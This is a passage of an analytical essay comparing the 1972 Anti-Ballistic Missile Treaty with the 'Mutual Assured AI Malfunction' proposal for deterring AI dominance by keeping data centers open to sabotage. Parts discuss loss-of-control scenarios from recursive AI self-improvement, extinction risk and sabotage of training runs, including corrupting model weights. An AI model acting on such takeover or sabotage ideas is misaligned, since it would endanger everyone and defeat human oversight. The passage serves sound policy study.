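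Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, replied that Iklé exaggerated how rigid the plans were, since an instant and massive counterattack was far from the only option. According to the Congressional Record's summary, he also argued that neither technology nor strategy could change the fact that the two countries held each other hostage. That still appears to be right fifty years later, but it doesn't answer Iklé's concerns about accidents or about whether a government should be content with the arrangement. The moral objection is much weaker when the hostages are data centers, although the worry about accidents and reckless leaders still applies.

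### What happened after 1972

The Soviet Union completed its defense around Moscow with 64 launchers and later rebuilt it with about 100. The American site in North Dakota cost roughly $6 billion and became fully operational on October 1, 1975. The next day, the House of Representatives voted to close it, and the Army shut it down within months. The United States then had no working defense against long-range missiles for as long as the treaty lasted.

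Henry Kissinger's staff had expected some of this. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which they wrote for the Moscow summit, lists likely criticisms of the treaty. One was that it left the United States with a "worthless" defense of its missiles and a "useless" defense of Washington that nobody wanted. Another was that the Soviets would at least get some protection from Chinese, British and French missiles. The imbalance never seems to have mattered much between the superpowers, presumably because 100 interceptors around one city could not have saved the Soviet Union from thousands of American warheads.

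The treaty did not stop the race in offensive weapons. Senator Edmund Muskie had hoped that it would, since both sides had developed MIRVs partly to get through large defenses that the treaty now ruled out. But according to the Congressional Record, he complained before the Senate voted that new offensive programs were going ahead. In 1979 William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that the treaty had succeeded but that there had been essentially no success in reducing offensive weapons. *The SALT Process* quotes him as saying that each side had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972.

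This counts against the simplest version of McNamara's theory, in which removing the defenses removes the reason to build missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action Reaction" Arms Race Narrative* (2021) argues that the whole theory misreads the history. Krepon takes the more moderate view that each side did react to the other, though not always in lockstep, and most clearly when MIRVs and missile defenses were maturing around 1970. Nobody knows how many more warheads there would have been if both countries had also built large missile defenses.

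#### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory, which Article VI prohibited for early-warning radars. The Soviet government claimed for six years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. In 1989 it admitted that the radar was a violation and agreed to take it down.

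The arrangements worked in that the Americans had found the violation without inspectors while the radar was still unfinished. But the commission could only discuss the matter, and the Soviets conceded only when Mikhail Gorbachev's government was trying to improve relations generally. The Reagan administration protested for years but did not withdraw from the treaty. One radar did not make a nationwide defense, and even critics who feared a Soviet breakout accepted that none existed. The Heritage Foundation's *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* acknowledged this, though it said Soviet work on defenses had barely slowed after 1972.

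The United States also tested the treaty's limits. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to research ways of shooting down missiles from space. Critics called it "Star Wars". Two years later his administration reinterpreted the treaty to allow the development and testing of space-based systems that relied on new technologies such as lasers. Article V appears to prohibit this, and many senators objected, including some who had voted for the treaty. Congress restricted funding for such tests, and the Clinton administration returned to the original reading in 1993. The dispute was possible because the negotiators had written separate, looser language about future defenses "based on other physical principles".

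#### Withdrawal and what followed

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty on December 13, 2001, and it took effect on June 13, 2002. He was concerned about a small attack by a country like North Korea or Iran, not a Russian one. According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, an account on the history site atomicarchive.com, workers broke ground a few days later on a missile defense site in Alaska that the treaty would have prohibited. The system now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. That is fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed, but they are meant to protect the entire country, which Article I prohibited regardless of the number of interceptors.

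Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after it took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone and a glide vehicle that maneuvers on its way to the target. He described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. That explanation is at least partly a convenient justification, since Soviet engineers began work on glide vehicles in the 1980s, while the treaty was in force. But the new weapons were well suited to getting past American defenses, as McNamara would have expected.

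In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious shield, since named Golden Dome, against every kind of missile attack, including those from Russia and China. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* (2026) reports that the first stage is meant only to stop a limited attack by a smaller country, or a "decapitation" strike meant to kill American leaders before they can order a response. A second stage with newer technology should follow in 2035. The general in charge puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that did everything in Trump's order. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026.

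Trump's plan also includes interceptors in space, which Article V would have banned. The Space Force gave 12 companies contracts for prototypes in April and has since dropped several of them from parts of the competition. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that these interceptors alone could cost more than $700 billion and that the Democrats who will control Congress from January doubt they are needed.

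Some experts who accept that a complete shield is impossible would settle for a smaller one. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* lists accidents, North Korean missiles and a "ragged retaliation" among the attacks it might handle. The last of these is the situation in the second row of the table. Protecting the president from a surprise attack should alarm Russia and China much less, because its main effect is to preserve the American ability to retaliate. But they may not assume that the shield will stop there, given the order that started it and the plans for 2035.

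### Did either side accept being vulnerable?

According to the traditional account, the superpowers learned that neither could gain from a missile shield and that both were safer without one, and they wrote this into the treaty. McNamara certainly held this view by 1967, as did many of the American negotiators.

Some historians and political scientists doubt that the leaders who approved the treaty believed in mutual assured destruction (MAD). In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), the historian John Maurer argues that Nixon and Kissinger mainly saw the talks as a way to compete. They hoped to limit areas where the Soviets were building fast and leave the United States free in those where its technology was better. Missile defense was a good concession because Congress was increasingly unwilling to pay for it. According to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, Nixon had both ethical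 and practical reservations about MAD. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he signed because he became convinced that additional missiles could quickly overwhelm the defenses of the time.

American war planning also seems to have departed from MAD. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a former head of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, as saying that his service never adopted MAD and always aimed at the enemy's forces. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, moved official doctrine in that direction, and President Carter went further in 1980. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's aides, later called assured destruction something of a "white lie", useful mainly for resisting the Air Force's requests for more weapons.

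Brendan Green and Austin Long argue in *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017) that Soviet leaders did not regard mutual vulnerability as settled during the 1970s and 1980s. They worried that better American weapons might one day destroy enough Soviet forces to make retaliation ineffective, and they kept trying to improve their position. If that is right, signing the treaty did not mean that either government had stopped looking for an advantage.

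The skeptics seem to have the better case about motives. Both sides kept building weapons that could destroy the other's missiles, which makes little sense for governments that were content to be vulnerable. But both governments still gave something up under the treaty. Garwin defended it as recognizing the "technical reality" that neither country could protect its population, and neither gave up a shield that could have stopped a full attack. Both could have built a partial shield, however, which the treaty ruled out and which would have mattered most after a first strike. A Soviet planner had good reason to prefer an America with 100 interceptors, or none, to one with several thousand.

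The motives still matter if the treaty is to serve as a model of a believable promise, because the United States never had to decide whether to give up a shield that was both effective and affordable. By 2001 it wanted only a modest defense against much weaker countries, and that was enough for it to leave. Russia could stay fairly calm because it still had thousands of warheads and no American system could stop more than a handful. By then its security depended far more on its own missiles than on the American promise.

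## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its advice against fortifying data centers

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* applied the logic of the 1972 treaty to data centers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They were partly responding to growing support in Washington for a crash program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build very advanced AI. A commission that advises Congress on China had called for one. Hendrycks and colleagues expected China to sabotage any such program before it succeeded. They thought that if each government expected the other to do this, neither would try to build one.

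### The argument for a standoff

The argument starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it. A rival in control could speed up all its weapons research at once. It might learn to find submarines at sea, track mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defense good enough to stop retaliation. The treaty's negotiators worried about this kind of defense, but one built with superintelligence might work. Hendrycks and colleagues present these as possibilities and add that other such weapons may exist that nobody can foresee today.

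A rival that lost control of its AI system might get everyone killed, including people in countries that had no part in building it. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control would be the likely result of a full-speed intelligence recursion with today's safeguards. They recall that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that governments in an AI race might accept a risk of more than ten percent.

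A state that fears domination wants to know that the leader will keep its promises, but a state that fears an accident could want to stop the project even if it trusted the leader's intentions completely. Exposed data centers help with both fears because they let the rival stop a project it considers reckless or hostile.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead to dominate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they point out that China was about six months behind in early 2025, could probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and could protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague who had worked closely on the original paper, reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. But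 the danger of domination then depends heavily on a process that remains hypothetical in its fully autonomous form.

Hendrycks and colleagues next claim that states facing such a threat will act. They mention that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so these cases are better evidence that governments consider such attacks than that they carry them out. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the situation to the American effort to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. That effort involved sabotage, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, while both China and the United States can.

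It is also unclear whether either government sees AI this way. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later and that China was probably not yet paying attention to the idea. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people regard training an AI model as a normal business activity and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the stakes, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but their case for the standoff then relies on a forecast of what officials will come to believe.

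The third claim is that AI projects are easy to disable. A rival could spy on a project, sabotage it covertly through insiders or hackers, launch an open cyberattack, or, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. The original paper argues that burying a data center would be slow and extremely expensive, and that a buried site would still be open to hackers and insiders.

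The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, is less confident. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably slow a project but not stop it, since developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model, and an attack on the hardware would be unlikely to reach all the chips. In the war games he had taken part in, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other, but this had not yet halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small.

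If all three claims hold, a state considering a bid for dominance should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds, and so should not begin. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default and say it requires no lengthy treaty negotiations, only that states recognize the situation they are in. The result would be a stalemate that delays superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates the alternative to deterrence with a diagram of what might follow from an American crash program to build superintelligence. The branches depend on whether China sabotages the program, which country pulls ahead, whether recursive AI self-improvement stays under control, and whether a decisive weapon emerges. Only one outcome is an American victory, and each of the others is a Chinese victory, a severe escalation, or the death of everyone. The diagram shows how many things have to go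 right for the program to succeed, but it gives no probabilities for them.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state can also expect to lose its project if *any* rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. The leading state therefore has to worry about Russia as well as China. The most nervous rival decides what is acceptable, so even a leading state that keeps its promise may have trouble satisfying every rival.

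### The step from the treaty to the data center

Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff between AI powers needs an agreement even though it exists by default. On their account, the superpowers came to see that missile defenses could upset the balance between them and responded by "safeguarding mutual vulnerabilities", which led to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They conclude that AI powers should not leave their own balance to chance, and recommend formal understandings not to fortify data centers.

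This is the traditional account of the superpowers' motives. There are doubts about it, but the recommendation can hold even if the account is wrong, because it requires only that a limit on defenses made each side less afraid of the other, whatever the signers believed.

The paper advises against fortifying data centers because, even if hardening is impractical, rumors of it could make a rival fear that a bid for AI dominance is coming. This reason is unexpected. One would expect the objection to be that fortification would work, as a nationwide missile shield might have worked against a weakened retaliation.

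The earlier numerical example, in which hardening the sites turned a bid from a losing gamble into one worth making, shows how a rumor could do this. Suppose the rival hears that the leader is secretly building a bunker for its chips. If it believes the leader will gain from a bid once the bunker is finished, it may decide to attack while it still can, even if no bunker exists. An understanding against fortification might help by making any large excavation near a power supply suspicious and the lack of one reassuring. But it can only calm fears about things the rival can check, and a government that meant to cheat would presumably dig somewhere the rival wasn't watching.

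Hendrycks and colleagues also advise against a second, much more feasible kind of hardening, which is security strong enough to keep out the best intelligence services. They want AI companies to be able to stop terrorists and disgruntled employees. But they argue that the higher level of security would take years of extreme effort, make escalation more likely, and drive away foreign researchers, since Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks also told Frazier and colleagues that security strong enough to stop a superpower would make things less stable.

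This is closer to retained vulnerability than the advice about bunkers, because a government could at least make spying and hacking much harder if it was willing to pay. But the main reasons given are cost and competitiveness, with stability as a further benefit. A Chinese analyst who saw weak security at an American laboratory could not tell whether the United States was reassuring China or just saving money. It would also be hard to find an American official willing to explain that the weakness was deliberate.

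### Keeping the standoff from turning into a war

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several other measures to go with the understanding on fortification. Some keep data centers open to sabotage, others limit the harm if sabotage happens, and a few do some of both.

The most direct way to keep data centers exposed is to get better at attacking them. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction calls for states to expand their ability to disable AI projects with cyberattacks, so that they do not have to resort to missiles. It suggests measuring progress on deterrence by the number of serious, undisclosed software flaws that could cripple a major AI project, a number that a defender would normally want to be zero. Relying on cyberattacks also limits damage, because disabling a training run this way kills nobody.

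A ladder of escalation that both sides know in advance mainly limits damage, because it makes each side less likely to mistake a limited attack on a computer system for the start of a war. The steps are spying, covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. The ladder also helps deterrence, since the leader in AI has to believe that its rival is ready to act.

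The threats at the top of the ladder, against targets unrelated to AI, differ in kind from the rest. MIRI points out that attacking such targets is deterrence by punishment, while sabotaging the AI project itself is deterrence by denial. A threat of punishment doesn't depend on exposed data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state could threaten other targets to stop a rival from finishing an underground site. So on their account, the standoff would continue if the chips were buried, but only the more dangerous threats would remain.

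Under the proposal, companies would also build large data centers far from cities. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks compared this to the Cold War idea of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of populations. If a power plant serves both a data center and a city, disabling the plant hurts many people who have nothing to do with AI.

Putting data centers in remote places leaves them as exposed as before and limits the harm to bystanders, but it could either strengthen or weaken deterrence. A rival is more likely to carry out a threat that won't kill civilians, but the leader also loses less if the sabotage happens. In the numerical example, if moving the sites away from cities cut the cost of a failed bid from 50 to 40, the probability of sabotage needed to deter a bid would rise from 67 to about 71 percent. Remote siting would then strengthen deterrence only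 if it made the rival enough more likely to act to offset the leader's smaller loss.

Greater transparency would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data center that merely runs chatbots. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. Transparency exposes projects that rivals might need to stop, and it protects ordinary sites from mistaken attacks.

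Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state has to know what is happening inside a data center before it can credibly threaten to respond, and it would get that knowledge only by making the threat. The objection seems strongest for a state that is bad at spying. A state that already has good sources inside its rival's companies can rely on them first and ask for inspections later. Hendrycks believes that China can see almost everything that happens inside American companies, so the circularity may be more of a problem for the United States than for China.

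The inspectors could themselves be AI systems. An AI system could examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the site was complying with an agreement. Human inspectors would be more likely to learn or leak secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this idea speculative but suggests it could be useful in the distant future, when AI development may need fewer chips or less concentrated ones. In that case, physical exposure would be a poor safeguard, and inspection would have to replace it.

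The authors mention joint off-switches only briefly, as a multilateral counterpart to sabotage. Presumably each country could halt certain projects through a mechanism that both had accepted in advance. This may be the most attractive measure on the list, because a rival could still stop a bid while avoiding most of the damage. But the authors don't explain how it would work or what would keep one side from disabling it. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission to continue, but they propose these to fight smuggling.

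### A description or a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they couldn't tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting that states would behave like this or recommending that they should, and chose to evaluate only the prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues had denied in an appendix that they were advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, comparing themselves to analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. But they do recommend where to build data centers, and they advise against fortifying them.

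A commenter who defended the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, and who seems to have been close to the work, agreed that it could have been clearer on this point. According to the commenter, the descriptive claim is that states can now watch and cripple any rival project that needs a vast concentration of chips, and have reason to do so if they see a large gap opening. The normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability even if the facts change, for example if developers come to need fewer chips in one place, governments make projects much harder to spy on, or someone finds a practical way to fortify the buildings.

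States that valued the stability of mutual vulnerability might then agree to keep their computing power centralized anyway, disclose its location and use, and not harden it. Such an agreement would go much further than the original paper's sentence about fortifications. It would be a concession, because a government would be concentrating its chips in a few places when it could safely spread them out. A rival could learn something from that choice, but not from vulnerability that nobody knows how to avoid.

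The commenter thought a state could impose some of these conditions by itself, for instance by threatening to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data center, while others would need both sides to agree. If the United States left its sites above ground only because China had threatened to attack a bunker, the United States would have the same incentives as under an agreement, but China would learn nothing about its intentions and so would have no more reason to trust it.

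The reply also describes what its writer calls "effective hardening". A state could leave its data centers physically exposed but threaten all-out retaliation against anyone who attacked them, and a rival might then not dare to attack. An agreement on tunnels and air defenses would not prevent this.

Six months after the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja stated the advice more cautiously, recommending that states avoid hardening AI development "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". This suggests that some hardening would be acceptable, though how much would depend on how the rival perceives it. They also wrote that more minimal forms of the arrangement need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

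They also argue that hardening can serve a purpose if a state pursues superintelligence despite its rivals' threats. The state will have to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. If it also rejects talks and transparency and ignores milder acts of sabotage, its rivals will have good evidence that it is hostile. The claim about hostility is less convincing than the claim about spending. Governments protect valuable things when others threaten them, and a state that had already suffered sabotage would have an obvious defensive reason to fortify its data centers. The other signs strengthen the evidence, but a peaceful government might also refuse to negotiate with a country that had just attacked it.

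Hendrycks and Khoja start from something very close to the commitment problem. They write that American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Their remedy is for Russia or China to rely on the threat of sabotage. They don't argue that the United States would make its promises more believable by staying exposed. That argument is compatible with theirs, but acting on it would require more of the leading country, which would have to choose to remain vulnerable and make sure that others knew it.

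Hendrycks and colleagues say that the standoff should not go on for decades, whereas the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date. They hope that growing wealth and better relations will eventually allow a slow intelligence recursion that many countries supervise, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits.

### Older and newer versions

Others had already proposed attacking data centers to enforce limits on AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, did so in Time magazine in March 2023. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, calls for shutting down all large training runs, capping the computing power that anyone may use for training, and tracking every advanced chip sold. It says countries that join an agreement on these limits should be willing to destroy a data center in a country outside it "by airstrike", even at the risk of war. Vice reported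 the proposal under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*.

Yudkowsky's plan also depends on data centers being exposed to airstrikes, but its purpose is different. He wants to stop everyone, including governments and militaries, and he says that nobody should frame the matter as a conflict between national interests. Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument on that conflict. They also reject moratoriums because, they argue, militaries want the dangerous capabilities and no state could trust the others to stop. Both plans assume that rivals can find a dangerous project and destroy it in time.

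In May 2025, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher described a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, which they treat as closely related to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, as one of four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as moderate. They favor an international ability to halt dangerous AI development.

The paper's contribution is to treat exposure as something states could design. It argues that stability depends on how well countries can see each other's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and how long a country would take to break out, all of which can change. Each side might use up its methods of sabotage as the other closed the gaps, making the arrangement unstable over time. To prevent this, countries could deliberately make projects easier for the right rivals to disrupt, and the paper asks what a "palatable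 and viable" version of placing bombs under each other's data centers would be. It also suggests a ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Or countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty.

These are mostly research questions, and Barnett and Scher don't claim to answer them. But a ban on bunkers and submarines is at least specific enough for two governments to negotiate over, unlike a general understanding not to fortify.

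### Who would give up what

Hendrycks and colleagues do not say which countries would join their formal understandings. Their examples are nearly always the United States and China, but any capable rival could threaten sabotage, and Russia could sabotage a project while having little AI industry of its own to expose in return. If an agreement exposed the two countries with the most data centers to attack by a third with little to lose, it would not be mutual in the way the 1972 treaty was.

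They also don't say what would count as fortification. The passage follows a discussion of putting data centers underground, so fortification presumably includes burial. It might or might not include air defenses, backup power, spare chips in other cities, or a company fixing a flaw in its cooling software. Any of these would make sabotage less effective, and many companies would want them anyway to protect against storms, equipment failures and criminals. Barnett and Scher's suggestion covers only bunkers and submarines, while the commenter's version would extend to how widely a country could spread its chips.

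It is also unclear which sites would have to remain exposed. The proposal calls for rivals to leave consumer services alone, but the same building can run a chatbot one month and train a new model the next. Since private companies own many of these buildings, a government would also need a way to stop them from protecting their own property, and perhaps a justification to give their insurers.

The largest omission is what the leader would get in return. In 1972, each country gave up a similar kind of defense and kept the missiles that deterred the other from attacking. In an understanding on data centers, the country with the larger and better sites would give up more, so it would probably ask its rivals to promise to leave those sites alone as long as it made no bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to make unjustified sabotage less likely, such as inspections and clearer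 communication, but not this promise.

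## Whether data centers are more like Cold War cities or Cold War missiles

The 1972 treaty left cities open to attack, but the strategists who approved of this wanted missiles, bombers and submarines to be as safe as possible. Anyone who applies the treaty's logic to AI therefore has to decide whether a data center is more like a city or more like a missile.

### Exposed people and exposed weapons

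Schelling explained the distinction with a gunfight in the Old West. Either man can kill the other, but the one who shoots first survives. Each therefore has a reason to draw even if he doesn't want a fight, and each knows that the other does too. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by shooting first. Schelling concluded that a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back, so measures against surprise attack should protect weapons before people.

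By this standard, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Schelling thought a defense with even odds of saving Chicago would be discouraging, but one that saved a large fraction of the American bombers might be enough to deter the attack altogether.

The theory also reverses the usual view of which weapons are worst. A weapon that can only kill civilians is "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by using it first. The owner of a weapon that can destroy enemy missiles is tempted to use it early, especially if the weapon is itself easy to destroy. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) added that enemies who understood this might sensibly agree to have different weapons, or even more of them.

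Glaser and Fetter (2016) applied similar reasoning to China in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* They concluded that the United States should stop seeking the ability to destroy most of China's nuclear missiles before they could reach American territory, partly because seeking it would push both governments to act quickly in a crisis. If the United States gave up this goal, both countries could have the retaliatory forces they needed at the same time.

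The theory therefore supports leaving populations exposed only when forces are protected. This is why the treaty could allow each country to defend a field of missile silos without defeating its own purpose.

### Three comparisons

A data center shares some features with a city, some with a weapon, and some with a missile defense site, the main subject of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

| If a data center is like | Leaving it exposed | Cold War theory would recommend |
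|---|---|---|
| A city, which its owner values | Gives the owner something to lose | Leaving it undefended |
| A missile, which a rival wants to destroy first | Gives both sides a reason to hurry | Protecting it or giving it up |
| A missile defense site, which would end the rival's ability to retaliate | Lets the rival stop the project before it is finished | Limiting what the owner may build |

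Comparing a data center to a Cold War city treats it purely as a hostage. The comparison fits in that data centers are expensive, many people depend on them, and their owner would badly want to keep them. But destroying a data center helps a rival catch up, whereas destroying a city brings it little except revenge. Losing a data center would also be a much smaller loss than losing a city, since the leader could rebuild it in a few years.

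Schelling followed the hostage idea to an uncomfortable conclusion, quoting his fellow nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that deterrence might call for "super-dirty bombs" so that an enemy would fear even the few that survived its attack. The equivalent for AI would be to put more of the leader's economy in the exposed data centers, so that losing one would hurt more. No government is likely to do this to make its promises credible, but companies may do it for commercial reasons.

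Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centers like missiles when they recommend building them in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos. But their advice against fortifying data centers treats them like cities, because it relies on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept cities exposed and allowed some defense of silos. A government could follow both pieces of advice, even though deterrence theory calls for leaving cities exposed and protecting missiles.

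A frontier data center resembles a missile in that it is a source of power, is easy to hit, and may help its owner achieve dominance only if the owner finishes before a rival acts. Schelling considered exposed weapons dangerous because they suggest that their owner expects to strike first, which invites the enemy to strike a little earlier. He thought negotiators might start by asking each other to abandon such weapons. If data centers are like these weapons, leaving them exposed on purpose is a mistake. The comparison is imperfect because a missile can destroy enemy forces within an hour, while a data center cannot hurt anyone until people or AI systems have turned its output into something dangerous. This leaves more time to think, though how much is uncertain.

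Comparing data centers to missile defense sites best captures the fear behind the proposal. A rival would object to a data center that might design a working missile shield for the same reason that Soviet planners objected to a nationwide American shield.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses, but it did not ask either country to leave its interceptors open to bombing. When the Soviet Union built a prohibited radar at Krasnoyarsk, the United States protested but never attacked it. The closest AI equivalent of the treaty would be a limit on AI projects, such as a cap on training runs or a ban on fully autonomous AI research. Leaving data centers exposed would be a way to enforce that limit through sabotage, and the treaty offers no precedent for that.

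### Retaliation and preemption

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In his account, peace held because each superpower could retaliate even after a nuclear attack, so neither could attack first and get away with it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, peace is supposed to depend on a standing threat to attack first. Mazarr concedes that both superpowers toyed with first-strike weapons, but he believes their senior leaders always recognized that a large nuclear attack would be futile. He thinks the AI equivalent of guaranteed retaliation is infrastructure that can survive an attack.

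He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned that sabotage could come too late to be of any use, because a country that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks might be able to prevent the attack altogether. By contrast, a submarine commander can retaliate days after a nuclear strike and still do terrible damage, which is what makes the threat of retaliation effective.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line, a visible attack and weapons that survive to retaliate. They judge that four are missing for AI and the other three are doubtful.

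*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the contrast a mathematical form. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attempt. With invented values of 10 for I and 1,000 for D, the prize must exceed 1,020 if the strike has an even chance of working. If the enemy protects its missiles better and the chance falls to 10 percent, the prize must exceed 9,100. The paper argues that an AI race has no such brake, because the winner would dominate completely and nobody could retaliate. Holding back would not make a country safer either, since its rival might cause the catastrophe anyway.

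The paper's conclusion depends on the leader being able to finish without interruption. If a rival can sabotage the project, failure again brings a loss and the same formula applies. In the earlier data center example, a bid had a 20 percent chance of success and a loss of 50 if it failed. With I set to zero, the prize must exceed 200 under the formula, so a prize of 100 was not worth pursuing. Exposure therefore gives the AI race something like the deterrent it otherwise lacks. However, a nuclear attacker suffers because it failed to destroy the other side's weapons, while an AI leader suffers only if its rival notices the bid and acts in time.

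Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are applying the wrong standard. They call the parallel with mutual assured destruction "pedagogical" and say their case rests on the features of AI. They argue that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, whereas states under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would preemptively sabotage a project they saw as an imminent threat. It therefore doesn't matter whether anyone can strike back after an attack, or whether the victim can identify the saboteur. They add that mutual assured destruction has worked even though its assumptions have often fit reality imperfectly.

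Sabotaging a country's AI project would not, in general, stop that country from sabotaging its rival's, because its hackers and missiles are mostly somewhere else. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay made this point in defense of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and it seems a good answer to the complaint that sabotage lacks a second strike. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction does not replace nuclear deterrence, so both countries would still have protected nuclear forces. Exposed data centers alongside protected missiles look a lot like the combination that Schelling favored.

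But if the parallel is only a teaching aid, the treaty's thirty years are not evidence that exposed data centers would be stabilizing. Giving up on attribution also causes trouble for a leader that wants to make a promise. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which gives saboteurs cover. That helps a rival that wants to stop a bid, but it means that when a training run fails, a leader that has kept its promise can't tell whether its rival attacked a site it was supposed to spare.

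Protected nuclear forces can also deter attacks on data centers. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The more China believes this threat, the safer American data centers are, and the less their vulnerability restrains the United States.

Mazarr's dispute with his opponents comes mostly from different expectations about AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, and many of its advantages to take years to realize. A well-protected data center would then be no more alarming than a well-hidden submarine, which Schelling was happy for both sides to have. If a data center were eventually used to design a missile shield, the rival country could still object when construction began. Hendrycks and Khoja think that an intelligence recursion could let one country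 undo everyone else's deterrent, so protecting the data center would be like protecting a half-built shield. If Mazarr is right about AI, leaving data centers exposed is dangerous and mostly unnecessary, because countries have much less to promise each other.

### Three hard cases

#### A site that serves consumers and trains frontier models

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for millions of people on the same campus where it trains its next model. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to show restraint toward consumer services, but that restraint would not cover this campus, even though destroying it would harm people who have nothing to do with a bid for dominance.

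Whether data centers are more like cities or missiles depends largely on how precisely a rival can attack them. Schelling noted that a missile aimed at a large city can miss by two or three miles without much difference, while one aimed at a buried weapon has to land almost on top of it. Like an attack on a city, a missile strike or power cut at a data center is imprecise, since it stops everything on the campus. To stop only the training run and leave the chatbot working, a rival needs access to the developer's systems to corrupt the model's weights or make chips fail more often.

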